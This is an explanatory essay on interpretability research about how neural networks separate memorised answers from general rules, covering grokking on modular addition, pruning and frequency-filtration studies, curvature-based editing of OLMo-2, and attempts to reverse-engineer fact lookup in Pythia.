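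Still, if the target is the network's own output, a loss lower than the network's is a mismatch. An exact explanation would reproduce the network's loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, and a comparison of average losses gives the same error whether the explanation's loss is too low or too high by a given amount. Under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard of explanatory faithfulness, a component that works against the right answer is also as much a part of the network as one that works towards it.

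How much the mismatch matters depends on the network being explained. Suppose Nanda's team had stopped training after 9,000 passes, just before cleanup. They found that restricting the logits to the key frequencies improved accuracy during training as well, because the restricted network could in effect generalise before training had removed the noise. At that stage, the explanation "it adds modulo 113" would describe a real mechanism in the network, but it would mispredict the network's answers to the large share of held-out pairs that the network still got wrong.

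So explanations that rest on the same correctly identified mechanism can outperform their networks by a negligible amount or a very large one. A better score shows that an explanation leaves something out, but not how much of the network's behaviour depends on what was left out.

### Pruning the memorising neurons

Cleanup removes memorised answers that the network no longer needs because it can compute them by addition. Addition doesn't produce the wrong labels in the training data, so the network can reproduce those only by memorising them. Doshi and colleagues used such labels to see where the network stores memorised answers.

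In the main experiments by Doshi's team, the network has a single layer of 500 neurons between input and output and adds two numbers modulo 97. Each neuron squares its input instead of applying a more common function. This lets mathematicians write down weights that solve the task, and in this solution each neuron's weights form a cosine wave. The team therefore knew what a neuron that contributes to addition should look like. They trained the network on half of the 9,409 input pairs and assigned random labels to 35% of that half.

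They measured how wave-like a neuron is with the inverse participation ratio (IPR), a quantity from physics. A Fourier transform of a list of weights gives the strength s of each frequency in it, and

IPR = Σ s⁴ / (Σ s²)².

The IPR is 1 if one frequency has all the strength, and 1/97, or about 0.01, if all 97 are equally strong. Each neuron has three lists of weights, for a, for b and for its effect on the output, and its score is the average IPR of the three.

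Without any regularisation (weight decay and other techniques that discourage a network from fitting every detail of its training data), the network both memorised and generalised, and its neurons fell into two clusters, one with high IPR and one with low. Doshi's team suspected that the high-IPR neurons add and the low-IPR neurons memorise, and tested this by pruning neurons one at a time, once from each end of the ranking:

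| | Held-out pairs | Correctly labelled training pairs | Mislabelled training pairs (share given the taught answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | near 100% | near 100% | near 100% |
| Lowest IPR removed first | stays high | stays high | falls steadily |
| Highest IPR removed first | falls | falls | stays high |

Removing the lowest-IPR neurons caused accuracy on the full training set to level off at around 65%. This is the expected score for a network that gives the true sum for every training pair, since 35% of the labels are random. Removing the highest-IPR neurons instead left a network that still produced many of the memorised wrong answers but was losing the ability to add.

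The division is less clean when measured by loss. The formula for the wave-like weights yields the right answer plus some unwanted terms, which cancel out only if there are very many neurons. With 500 neurons, some remain. Doshi and colleagues found that in networks trained with little or no weight decay, the low-IPR neurons also help to cancel these terms. Pruning those neurons therefore lowers the test loss by removing interference from memorised answers, but raises it by removing this correction. Accuracy hardly reflects this trade-off, because it depends only on which logit is highest.

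Regularisation changed the balance between the two groups of neurons. With strong weight decay, the network gave the true sum even for training pairs whose label was wrong, and neurons that add had replaced almost all the low-IPR neurons. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, had a similar effect. Doshi's team suggest that this is because many neurons can share a frequency, so addition survives the loss of a few, whereas a memorised answer may not. Batch normalisation (BatchNorm) rescales each neuron's output and multiplies it by a learned weight. It left the low-IPR neurons in the network but gave them smaller weights, so they had little effect on its output.

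With moderate weight decay, the network reproduced only some of the wrong labels it was trained on. When Doshi's team pruned the high-IPR neurons, which do the addition, the network reproduced more of them. It had evidently stored some wrong answers that the adding neurons normally outweighed. The logits are consistent with this, since on mislabelled pairs they peak at both the true sum and the wrong label, and the network outputs whichever is higher. A network can therefore contain a memorised answer that never appears in its output, and an explanation that matched only its outputs would miss it.

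Doshi and colleagues also trained transformers and deeper networks with ReLU neurons, which set negative inputs to zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Weight decay again favoured wave-like input weights over memorisation. But dropout mostly prevented transformers from learning the task, and batch normalisation did not stop the deeper ReLU networks from memorising. The pruning results come from the simple network with squaring neurons.

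### A rule that the network's answers conceal

In a much harsher test, Liu and Lu trained networks with a single layer of ReLU neurons on addition modulo 113 and gave wrong labels to up to 80% of the training pairs. At 80%, about 5,100 of the 6,384 training pairs have wrong answers and fewer than 1,300 have right ones, but addition is still the only regularity in the data.

At high noise, the networks did badly on held-out pairs. Either they had not learned to add, or they had learned but their memorised answers outweighed the results of the addition. To find out which, Liu and Lu developed frequency filtration. For each neuron, they find the strongest frequency in its output weights, then keep only that frequency in the output weights and in the two lists of input weights. The filtered neurons form one network, and everything the filter removed forms another.

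Even when 80% of the labels were wrong, the filtered network answered held-out pairs almost perfectly. The residual network retained most of the memorised labels but contributed little on held-out pairs. The full network had therefore learned the rule, though its answers did not show it. Two further checks support this. When Liu and Lu replaced the ReLU function with squaring after training, the network added as well as before or better, and reproduced fewer of its wrong labels. The waves that remained after filtering were also aligned with one another as the known solution for squaring neurons requires.

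Filtration does not split the network into two parts whose outputs add up to the original output. Suppose the strongest frequency contributes 3 to a ReLU neuron's input on some pair and the residue contributes −5. The neuron outputs 3 in the filtered network and 0 in the residual network. In the original network, its input is −2, so it outputs 0 and contributes nothing to the addition. This is one way the weights can contain a rule that does not show up in the network's answers.

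Liu and Lu also tried to separate the two kinds of computation by selecting whole neurons, as Doshi's team had. They ranked neurons by IPR and, separately, by neuron strength, their estimate of the largest effect a neuron could have on the output, which doesn't assume that the rule involves waves. They then kept the number of top-ranked neurons that gave the best accuracy on correctly labelled validation pairs. This improved accuracy, especially when the noise was light, but far less than filtration did. Filtering only the selected neurons was still less accurate than filtering all of them, so the discarded neurons must have contained part of the rule. Liu and Lu conclude that the rule is spread across the network, and that generalisation and memorisation are "deeply entangled at the neuronal level".

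Filtration had a less dramatic effect in Liu and Lu's one test on a transformer, where it weakened memorisation without eliminating it. Before filtration, the network reproduced all its training labels, right and wrong, and scored 76.8% on held-out pairs. Keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its final weights raised that score to 87.8%. The network then reproduced 36.8% of the wrong labels but still reproduced 98.1% of the right ones.

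The order of learning does not provide an easy way to separate the two either. In the first passes through the data, the networks learned wrong labels slightly faster than right ones. Liu and Lu think this is because each example in the smaller group gets a stronger push when the network trains on all its data at once. The effect also appeared briefly when they trained a network on images of handwritten digits with 5% wrong labels. The network reproduced 10.9% of the wrong labels and 2.9% of the right ones after one pass, and 6.5% and 46.3% after two.

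### Do the two studies conflict?

Doshi and colleagues write that their network assigned "distinct and independent sub-networks" to the rule and to memorisation, which sounds like the opposite of entanglement. But the experiments differ in several respects:

| | Doshi and colleagues (pruning experiment) | Liu and Lu |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 500, squaring | 17 to 4,097, mostly ReLU |
| Training loss | mean squared error | cross-entropy |
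| Wrong training labels | 35% | up to 80% |
| What they separated | whole neurons | frequencies within each neuron, and whole neurons |
| Held-out accuracy beforehand | near 100% | poor at high noise |
| Held-out accuracy afterwards | stays high | near-perfect after filtration, smaller gains from selecting neurons |

The most important difference is what pruning had to achieve. Doshi's network already added almost perfectly, so pruning only had to remove the memorised answers without damaging that ability. Liu and Lu needed pruning to recover a rule that the network's answers did not show. Removing neurons that contain a little of the rule and a lot of memorised material would therefore be harmless in Doshi's case but a loss in Liu and Lu's.

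Liu and Lu's findings overlap with Doshi's more than the wording suggests. In sufficiently wide networks, Liu and Lu also found that the neurons most useful for held-out pairs were separate from those needed to reproduce the wrong labels. Doshi's low-IPR neurons helped with addition by cancelling unwanted terms, which is a mild form of entanglement.

The measurements don't contradict each other, but the general claims do if we apply either to all small networks. Pruning whole neurons can separate the two kinds of computation in a network with squaring neurons and moderate noise, but it recovers much less of the rule from a ReLU network with heavy noise. The studies differ in neuron type, loss function and amount of noise, so comparing them can't show which of these explains the different results. Liu and Lu's own results suggest that noise contributes, because they found fewer wave-like neurons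 when more labels were wrong.

Neither method would undo another form of entanglement. *Reason to Rote* (2025) examines models that learn reasoning tasks from partly wrong labels. Its evidence suggests that, on mislabelled examples, these models first compute correct intermediate results and then reuse them in higher layers to produce the memorised label. If the models switched to a separate mechanism for these examples, there should be no trace of the correct answer inside them. Because the memorised answers depend on the general computation, deleting it from such a network would remove them too, whereas in Doshi's network they largely survived.

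### What separation can settle

When Doshi's team pruned the adding neurons instead of the memorising ones, the network kept producing the wrong answers it had memorised while it lost the ability to add. If the first pruning experiment meant that an explanation could leave out the memorising neurons, this one would mean that it could leave out the adding neurons too. The experiments show only that each ability can survive without the other, and the preference for explaining the rule comes from the researcher.

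Pruning also produces a different network. If it removed every memorised label from Doshi's network, the new network would disagree with the old one on about 1,600 of the 9,409 pairs, or 17%. "It adds modulo 97" would describe the pruned network very well, but not the original. The contrast is sharper in Liu and Lu's case, where a network that has memorised a training set with 80% wrong labels gives the wrong answer to at least 40% of all possible pairs, not counting its mistakes on held-out pairs. Although this network contains the rule, an explanation limited to the rule would describe its behaviour poorly.

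Separation provides evidence about the network's internal steps. Doshi's team tested the claim that the remaining neurons add by removing the low-IPR neurons and finding that the network could still add. Separation also makes exceptions easier to include in an explanation. Researchers who know which neurons memorise can run the network on a pair with and without them. If removing them changes the answer from 45 to 7, the researchers have found an exception without needing a complete list. A cleaner separation therefore leaves less excuse for omitting the memorised part.

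Entanglement does not settle the question either, because a description of the rule can still be true when the rule is spread across all the neurons. But no set of neurons then corresponds to the rule, so researchers can't test the description by deleting the other neurons. They need to divide the network another way, such as by frequency. Both studies found the right division by starting from the known solution to modular addition. Selecting neurons by strength does not rely on that solution, but it recovered much less of the rule at high noise, and Liu and Lu still needed correct answers to decide how many neurons to keep. For a task whose rule nobody knows yet, researchers would have to decide what counts as general before they could separate it from what the network memorised.

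## Separating them in language models

Nobody has a formula for continuing text, so researchers studying language models need a test of generality that doesn't require knowing the rule. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) propose treating a part of the weights as general if many inputs depend on it, and as a likely store of memorised text if few do.

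### Ordering weights by curvature

The method measures use by the curvature of the loss. If training has brought the loss to a minimum, moving the weights a small distance d in some direction raises the loss by about ½hd², where h is the curvature in that direction. The larger h is, the more a given move raises the loss, and when h is close to zero, the weights can move with little effect.

A complete record of the curvature has an entry for every pair of weights, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion weights. Merullo's team therefore used K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature), which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015 to make training more efficient. K-FAC handles one weight matrix at a time. The matrix turns a list of activations, a, into a list of outputs, and the gradient, g, records how much the loss would change if each output changed slightly. K-FAC estimates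 the curvature as

F ≈ G ⊗ A, where A = mean of aaᵀ and G = mean of ggᵀ.

A records which activations tend to be strong together, G does the same for gradients, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of G by every entry of A, so the estimate is high where strong activations feed outputs that the loss is sensitive to. The estimate takes little compute because K-FAC makes two simplifications, described in *AI Engram* (2026). It treats the layers as independent of one another, and within each layer it treats the activations as independent of the gradients.

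The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and record a and g at the matrices in its MLP blocks. The gradients use answers sampled from the model's own predictions, so the text needs no labels.
2. Calculate A and G.
3. Split each weight matrix W into components. The eigenvectors of A are patterns of input, v₁, v₂ and so on, each with a strength μ. Those of G are patterns of output, u₁, u₂ and so on, each with a strength λ. Component (i, j) responds to input pattern vⱼ by producing output pattern uᵢ. Its size in W is uᵢᵀWvⱼ, and its estimated curvature is λᵢμⱼ.
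4. Rank the components by curvature, keep them from the top down until they account for a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero.

Suppose a matrix has two input patterns with strengths 3 and 1, and two output patterns with strengths 4 and 1. Its four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. A threshold of 60% keeps the first component and deletes the other three.

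Merullo and colleagues worked mainly with OLMo-2 7B, an open language model whose training text is public. They applied the 60% threshold to two matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of the model's 32 layers.

### Why memorised examples look flat on average

Earlier research seems to support deleting the opposite end of the ranking, because it found that the loss on a single memorised example is sharply curved. If a model reproduces an example exactly, a slight change to the weights involved can break the recall and greatly increase the loss on that example.

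Averaging curvature over many examples can reverse which of two directions is sharper. Suppose one of 10,000 training examples is memorised and has a curvature of 1,000 in direction m, where the other examples have none. In direction s, which serves a general skill, every example has a curvature of 5. For the memorised example, m is 200 times as sharp as s. But the average curvature over all 10,000 examples is only 0.1 in m, so on average s is 50 times as sharp as m. Other memorised examples don't raise the average in m, because each has its own sharp directions.

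The team checked this by measuring activations. At the input to the MLP block in layer 22, the half of the directions with the lowest curvature responded 23.1% more strongly to memorised text than to other text. The tenth with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to the other text. Both kinds of text activate directions at both ends of the ranking, so these are differences of degree.

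Average curvature measures how widely a model uses a direction, not whether the direction belongs to a rule. A rule that applies to few texts will look flat, while a passage that is repeated constantly in the training text may not. After the edit, OLMo-2 7B misquoted the first line of *Harry Potter* by adding "London" to the Dursleys' address, but it still recited the start of the United States Constitution correctly.

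### What the edit removed

Merullo's team tested recitation on training passages that the original model could complete word for word. Given 64 tokens, the model had to produce the next 48. They also tested it on the last eight tokens of 512 historical quotations that had not been used to tune the edit. They compared the edit with two other methods. BalancedSubnet takes a list of passages to forget and learns which individual weights to switch off. Singular value decomposition (SVD) ranks components by their size in the weight matrix and ignores curvature.

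| | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| SVD edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

BalancedSubnet mostly suppressed text like the passages on its list, whereas the curvature edit also worked on quotations that were not on any list of text to remove. SVD did about as well in this model, so the result doesn't depend entirely on curvature. In the 1-billion-weight version of OLMo-2, the curvature edit had a clearer advantage, leaving 27.7% of the quotations intact, compared with 39.6% for SVD.

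The edit made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, rose from 19.0 to 22.8, which means the loss went up by about 0.18. The team needed some memorised passages to decide which layers to edit, and they don't claim to have erased the memories, which may resurface after further training.

They then measured what else the model had lost:

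| Task | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating true/false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |
| Science questions, with the relevant fact supplied | 88.8% | 89.4% | 101% |
| Trivia, with a Wikipedia page supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 74% |
| School mathematics word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
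| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 40% |

The losses in factual recall are unsurprising, since a model has to store facts. They were largest for rare facts. Accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78% relative to the original, while accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed, though the team could rank the facts by frequency only roughly. Removing rarely used components therefore also removes correct answers to unusual questions. This is consistent with earlier research, which, according to *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026), suggests that memorising atypical examples can improve performance on rare kinds of input.

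Arithmetic is a difficult case because it is a clear example of a rule. In one word problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as the original had until it reached 20 + 80 + 160, then answered 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues say the original may have memorised many sums, but they also suggest that precise calculation may need specialised components that little else uses. They cite Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that language models add by trigonometry, much as the small networks do. Goodfire, the company where the team works, describes the edit as potentially heavy-handed in *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*.

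BalancedSubnet provides some evidence that recitation and arithmetic can be separated. It cut recitation of the training passages to 6.0% but left multistep arithmetic at 27.2%, almost its original level. This evidence is weaker because the model often just repeated the word "measure" when prompted with memorised text, so the method may have blocked the recitation without removing what the model had stored.

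The curvature edit gave its clearest result on images. The team trained a vision transformer on photographs, 10% of which had random labels. After the edit, the model gave the wrong label it had been taught for 3.5% of the randomly labelled photographs, down from 81.6%, and the correct label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new photographs also rose, from 67.0% to 71.7%. The network had evidently learned enough to label many of the randomly labelled photographs correctly, but memorisation had prevented it from doing so. The same check is impossible for most of what a language model memorises, because a recited passage of text usually has no correct answer to recover.

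### Models that learn false equations

Low-curvature components matter for both recitation and arithmetic, but this doesn't show that a memorised answer uses the rule. *Reason to Rote* investigates whether it does, using models that learn false statements. It opens with a model that has memorised 42 + 58 = 137 but still answers 87 + 19 correctly.

Yupei Du and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on two tasks and gave 5% of the training examples wrong answers. In the first task, adding four-digit numbers, 2,000 of the 40,000 training sums were false, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. Every digit of a false answer differed from the corresponding digit of the true one (here 5485), so partly correct addition couldn't produce it. The second task was to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" using facts in the training data, in this case that Drew mentors Adam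 and has a crush on Helen. Of the 6,400 training questions, 320 had a wrong name as their answer.

The trained models gave nearly all the answers they had been taught, right or wrong, and also answered held-out questions almost perfectly. They learned in the opposite order to the grokking network that Nanda's team studied. Partway through training, the addition model gave the true sum for almost all the false equations, although it had never seen those sums. It switched to the false answers only later in training.

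Du's team then checked whether the finished model still computed the true sum. They used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to an earlier layer to see which answer that layer favours. On the false equations, the third of the four layers favoured the true first digit about 50% of the time and the false one about 10%. By the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. The model worked out the true answer and then overrode it. When the researchers supplied the true first digit, the model completed the true sum almost every time.

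A model could compute the true answer and still retrieve the false one independently. In the question about Adam, the model has to identify Drew before it can arrive at Helen, but it shouldn't need to identify Drew to recall a wrong name that it memorised for the whole question. To test this, the researchers deleted the directions in the activations that identified the middle person and let the model continue. This harmed performance on held-out questions most, as expected, but it also substantially reduced the probability of the memorised wrong names, especially when they made the deletion in the third layer.

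The circuits they extracted also overlap. When they required 99% faithfulness, measured by logits, the circuit for held-out answers to the relationship questions contained 19% of the model's connections. About 95% of those connections were also in the circuit for memorised answers, which was nearly twice as large. At 90% faithfulness, the smaller circuit for held-out answers shared only 63% of its connections, so the overlap depends on how strict the requirement is.

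In the addition model, the researchers traced the override to individual neurons. One neuron responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. Its activation on 3536 + 4028, which equals 7564, was 2.07 before memorisation and 0.18 after the model had memorised the false answer 6108, although the neuron's overall pattern had barely changed. The researchers call such exceptions "outlier heuristics". When they replaced the MLP activations with those from before memorisation, the model's support for the false answers dropped sharply, while its answers to held-out problems stayed correct.

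So in these models, memorised answers depend on both the general computation and other parts of the network. For example, disabling the attention heads that read the second digit of each number made the models worse at reproducing the false answers but barely affected held-out sums. The models were small, and at most 10% of the labels were wrong. A larger model with half a billion weights, also trained from scratch on false sums, likewise computed the true answer first and then overrode it.

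### Bypassing attention

Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, looked for a division between memorised content and learned rules across blocks, the repeated units of attention heads followed by an MLP. They tested six GPT-Neo and Pythia models, with 1.3 to 12 billion parameters, on passages the models had memorised from real training text. They replaced the attention weights with the identity matrix in one block at a time, so that each token in that block attended only to itself. The rest of the block worked as usual.

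Bypassing attention in a late block considerably reduced recitation, with little loss on tests of reasoning and language. Bypassing it in an early block also stopped recitation, but the model produced gibberish and its test scores fell to the level of guessing. In larger models, bypassing attention in a late block reduced recitation less. When Menta and colleagues bypassed a quarter of the blocks at once, exact recitation fell almost to zero whichever quarter they chose, and bypassing the last quarter harmed other abilities least.

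They explain the difference between early and late blocks with a bound on how far one bypass can move the last token's representation:

change ≤ (1 + ‖W‖) · M · (1 − α) + approximation error.

α is the share of the token's attention that already goes to itself, M is the largest distance between its representation and another token's, and ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the MLP, treated as approximately linear, can stretch a change. Later blocks can amplify the change, so an early bypass can do more damage. The bound limits the damage but doesn't show that a late bypass affects memorised text in particular.

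A simpler explanation for some of the result is that exact recitation is fragile. If a slightly disturbed model picked each token correctly 95% of the time, it would recite a 32-token passage without a mistake only 19% of the time, while its score on multiple-choice questions might hardly change. A large fall in recitation can therefore come from a small, general disturbance, and doesn't establish that late attention stores the passages.

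### What an account of the rule omits

Suppose a researcher explains the relationship model by saying that it identifies the middle person and then finds that person's crush. If the memorised names came from a separate lookup table, this explanation would fully describe one part of the model, and the researcher could say which part it leaves out. But the model also uses the middle person to produce the memorised names, so the explanation omits a second use of the mechanism it describes. A reader would expect deleting the middle person to affect only answers that require combining two facts, but the experiment contradicts this.

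The same applies to the neuron that responds to sums in two ranges. That description is right for almost every input but wrong for 3536 + 4028, and the researcher can't attribute the exception to a different neuron. Those who want to explain only the rule can still leave the exception out as an idealisation, but they can't justify this by saying that memorisation happens somewhere else. Explaining the false answers in these models also requires the rule, because the models build those answers partly from its intermediate results.

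### What would count as clean separation

If memorisation and general ability were cleanly separated, removing the part responsible for either one would leave the other intact. When Doshi's team pruned the adding neurons in their small network, the memorised answers largely survived. None of the language-model experiments shows separation in both directions. The curvature edit removes only low-curvature components, so it can't show whether recitation would survive without the others. Bypassing early attention blocks destroys recitation along with everything else. In Du's relationship model, deleting the middle person damaged both kinds of answer.

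The separation should also extend to memorised examples that researchers didn't use to find it. The curvature edit did well on this with quotations. On everything else, the edited model should behave like the original. BalancedSubnet did better on this than the curvature edit, scoring 0.97 against 0.91 on a measure where 1 means that the edited model ranks its most likely next tokens exactly as the original did.

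Finally, the test passages must actually be memorised. Researchers usually count a passage as memorised if the model completes it exactly, but a model can sometimes do that by following a pattern. One passage in the curvature study was a list of numbers rising by ten, and the edited model continued it correctly for several steps. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, in *Guess or Recall?*, found that a significant proportion of the passages that Pythia models complete exactly are guesses of this kind. Their classifiers, trained on the models' attention patterns, reliably distinguished guessed passages from recalled ones. Guessing involved mainly the lower layers, while recall relied on links between neighbouring tokens in the upper layers, which is consistent with the effect of bypassing late attention. After an edit that removed only memories, the model should still complete the guessed passages,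 so including them in the test set would make a successful edit look like a failure.

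## Describing memorised content that follows no rule

An explanation that matches a network's outputs has to specify the network's memorised answers, regardless of where the network stores them. If the answers follow no rule, the explanation has to list them. Information theory measures the length of such a list in bits, and specifying one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits.

### The exceptions in bits

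The invented network has 12,769 pairs and 113 possible answers for each, so a table of all its answers takes

12,769 × log₂ 113 ≈ 87,100 bits.

A reader who already knows the rule needs to learn only which 383 pairs are exceptions and which of the 112 wrong answers the network gives for each one. This takes

log₂ C(12,769, 383) + 383 × log₂ 112 ≈ 5,100 bits,

where C(12,769, 383) is the number of ways to choose 383 pairs from 12,769. The rule itself costs almost nothing. "It adds modulo 113" has 18 characters, or 144 bits at eight bits per character. The rule and the list together take about 5,200 bits, or 6% of the length of the table, and reproduce every output. But 97% of this description is about 3% of the answers.

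If the errors are random, no notation is likely to shorten the list much. Each description can pick out only one list, and there are far fewer short descriptions than long ones, so fewer than one in 1,000 of the possible lists can be shortened by more than ten bits. But if the errors had a pattern, such as every wrong answer being the true sum plus one, the reader would need only their locations, which take about 2,500 bits. If the locations followed a rule too, the explanation would need no list.

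### How Pythia 2.8B recalls an athlete's sport

A list gives the outputs but not the steps that produce them. In a 2023 project called Fact Finding, Google DeepMind's interpretability team looked for those steps in Pythia 2.8B, an open language model that had memorised which sports many athletes play. The prompt gave one example about golf, then named an athlete and left the sport blank. The team used 1,500 athletes from baseball, basketball and American football, and kept only those for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. The results therefore don't cover the model's mistakes.

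Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" is enough to identify a basketball player, so the model has to combine the parts of a name. The team found that it does this in three stages:

1. The first two layers bring the parts of the name together at its last token.
2. The MLPs in the next five layers turn the combined name into a representation that contains the sport.
3. Attention heads in later layers, one of them especially important, carry the sport to the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer.

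The team checked this account by simplifying the model. They first replaced the last stage with a linear classifier, a weighted sum of activations for each sport, and accuracy on the selected athletes fell from 100% to 98%. They then also removed the text before the name and all attention after the first two layers. Accuracy was still 94% with enough MLP layers, and 85% with only the five.

These five layers have about 50,000 neurons, and the team wanted to know how they look up an athlete's sport. A single neuron can recognise a single athlete by computing max(0, M + J − 1), where M is 1 if the first name is Michael and J is 1 if the surname is Jordan. A network with one neuron per athlete would be easy to explain but would use neurons inefficiently. Google DeepMind tested a more efficient version, in which many neurons each detect several names in one step and then supply all the facts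 the model has stored about those athletes. Cutting the connections between the five layers considerably harmed the model's performance, which counts against this version because its layers would not need to pass intermediate results to one another. This version would also use the same neurons for every fact about an athlete, but mostly different neurons mattered for each of nine facts about Michael Jordan.

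The other hypothesis was that the early layers scramble each name into a distinctive code, and the later layers look up the code. There is a good reason to scramble. If a neuron simply adds a score for the first name to a score for the surname, then

score(Michael Jordan) + score(Tim Duncan) = score(Michael Duncan) + score(Tim Jordan).

A neuron that responds to both basketball players must then respond to at least one of the mixed-up names. The layers broke up this additive structure, though not completely. But the team could predict the sport from the activations a little better after each layer, whereas pure scrambling would leave no trace of the sport until the lookup began. The early layers also reacted more strongly to names the model knew. A weaker version of the hypothesis may still be true, but the team found it extremely hard to test.

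One neuron had a fairly clear role. It was more active for baseball players, and replacing its activation with an average raised the model's loss on them from 0.167 to 0.284. But even this neuron responded to the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External links". The team concluded that it had mostly failed to reverse-engineer the lookup.

### Can there be meaningful steps without a rule?

Google DeepMind then argued that the failure should not be surprising. The team defines pure memorisation as a task in which known examples don't help with a new one, except by showing how common each answer is. For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help anyone guess Donovan Mitchell's team.

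In a task with a rule, a network can use intermediate results that many inputs share, such as the cosines in modular addition. The team calls a property shared by many inputs a macrofeature, and a property of one input (or a few closely related ones) a microfeature. By definition, a pure memorisation task has no macrofeature that helps to determine the answer, because a network could use such a feature to generalise. Any intermediate results must therefore be either irrelevant macrofeatures, such as "the first name is George", or arbitrary mixtures of microfeatures. A neuron might output 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge and so on, with no description shorter than the full list. The team concludes that a lookup has no step-by-step interpretation except the lookup table itself.

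This argument is persuasive about shared categories, but it doesn't rule out every kind of step. Researchers could describe what a scrambling stage does, even though each code would stand only for the name it came from. The team also suggests that each neuron might make a weak prediction, with the output adding these predictions together. Either account would explain how the network organises its lookup, but a reader would still need the list to find any particular answer.

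A partly computed answer is another possible intermediate step. The argument excludes properties such as "plays basketball" on the grounds that they depend on the answer and appear only after the lookup. But in Pythia the lookup spans five layers and the sport gradually becomes easier to read, so "probably baseball" could well be an intermediate result.

The relationship model that Du's team studied is a harder case for DeepMind's argument. The middle person in a question could not help predict the random wrong name, but the model still relied partly on that person to produce it, so it evidently used an irrelevant macrofeature to retrieve a memorised answer. DeepMind's argument shows that a network doesn't need such steps, but a network that has already learned a rule may use them anyway. The exceptions it memorised may then have a partial explanation that the answers of a network trained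 only to memorise would lack.

Many tasks also don't fully fit the definition because they mix a rule with exceptions. Adding "s" usually forms an English plural, but a model must memorise exceptions such as "children". The team calls this memorisation with rules of thumb, and expects researchers to find meaningful intermediate results for the regular cases and pure lookup for the exceptions. The invented network fits this description, though its rule of thumb is unusually good.

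A weaker regularity saves fewer bits than its accuracy might suggest. Suppose 1,500 athletes are evenly divided among three sports, so that listing their sports takes 1,500 × log₂ 3 ≈ 2,380 bits. If guesses based on names alone were right 70% of the time, with the errors split evenly between the other two sports, correcting them would still take about 1,770 bits. Related facts can save much more, because a list of the athletes' teams makes a separate list of their sports unnecessary.

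The team also suggests asking why a network gives an answer instead of how, and looking for the reason in the training data. For the invented network, the sentence "on training pairs it gives the training label, and on all other pairs it adds" reproduces every output. But the reader needs the training data to use this explanation, so the 5,100 bits have only moved from the explanation to the data.

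More recent research builds a lookup instead of dissecting one. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) construct MLPs that store chosen facts without retraining. Because they specify the construction, they know how these MLPs store facts. This shows that a mechanism for storing arbitrary facts can be intelligible. Trained models may use a different mechanism, and Dugan's team thinks it is still unclear how language models store facts.

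### Networks that store data points

In a very small network, researchers can see memorised examples directly. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained networks at the AI company Anthropic to compress a list of 10,000 numbers into two numbers and then reconstruct it. Each of the 10,000 numbers represents a feature of the input and is zero 99.9% of the time, so a typical input has about ten active features. The network computes

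h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where x is the input, x′ is the reconstruction, W and b are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Since h has only two coordinates, the researchers could plot it.

With few training examples, the examples formed the corners of a regular polygon, while the features were scattered without order. With many examples, five of the features formed a pentagon and the network largely ignored the others. Between these extremes, neither the examples nor the features formed a tidy pattern, and the loss on new inputs was highest. The researchers describe memorisation in this network as treating single data points as features.

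Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, replicated the experiment and saw the same three regimes. His networks began to learn features at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000, a difference that neither he nor Henighan's team could explain. In further experiments, he found that the networks switched to learning features when each feature had appeared roughly ten times in the training data.

Jermyn also repeated some of the examples. When one example appeared five times among 30,000, the network stored it and four features, instead of five features. With more than five repeated examples, the network stored five of them and no features. Jermyn explains this by comparing how much each option reduces the loss. A feature is active in a fraction p of the T training examples, so learning it helps T × p times. An example has about N × p active features, where N is the total number of features, so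 memorising one that appears R times helps R × N × p times. Memorising an example therefore reduces the loss more than learning a feature when R is greater than T/N, up to a constant factor. His measurements were noisy but roughly agreed with this for larger datasets.

These networks are an exception to the Fact Finding project's pessimistic conclusion, because they look disordered when described by features but have a simple structure when described by examples. A reader still needs a list to know which example is at which corner, but researchers can explain how the network stores the examples. However, this task is much easier to analyse than recalling facts, because the network only has to reproduce its input. The researchers also found that the pattern was clearest when the examples had almost nothing in common.

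Chris Olah, one of Henighan's co-authors, tried a related measurement on a network that recognises handwritten digits. For each training image i, he calculated

D = max over v of (v · hᵢ)² / Σⱼ (v · hⱼ)²,

where hⱼ is the list of activations for image j and v is a direction in those activations. D is close to 1 if some direction responds almost only to image i. Most images had similar scores, but a few scored almost 100 times higher than the typical image, and these tended to be strange-looking digits. Olah found it tempting to conclude that the network had memorised them, but called the evidence far from conclusive.

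### Why rare cases need memorisation

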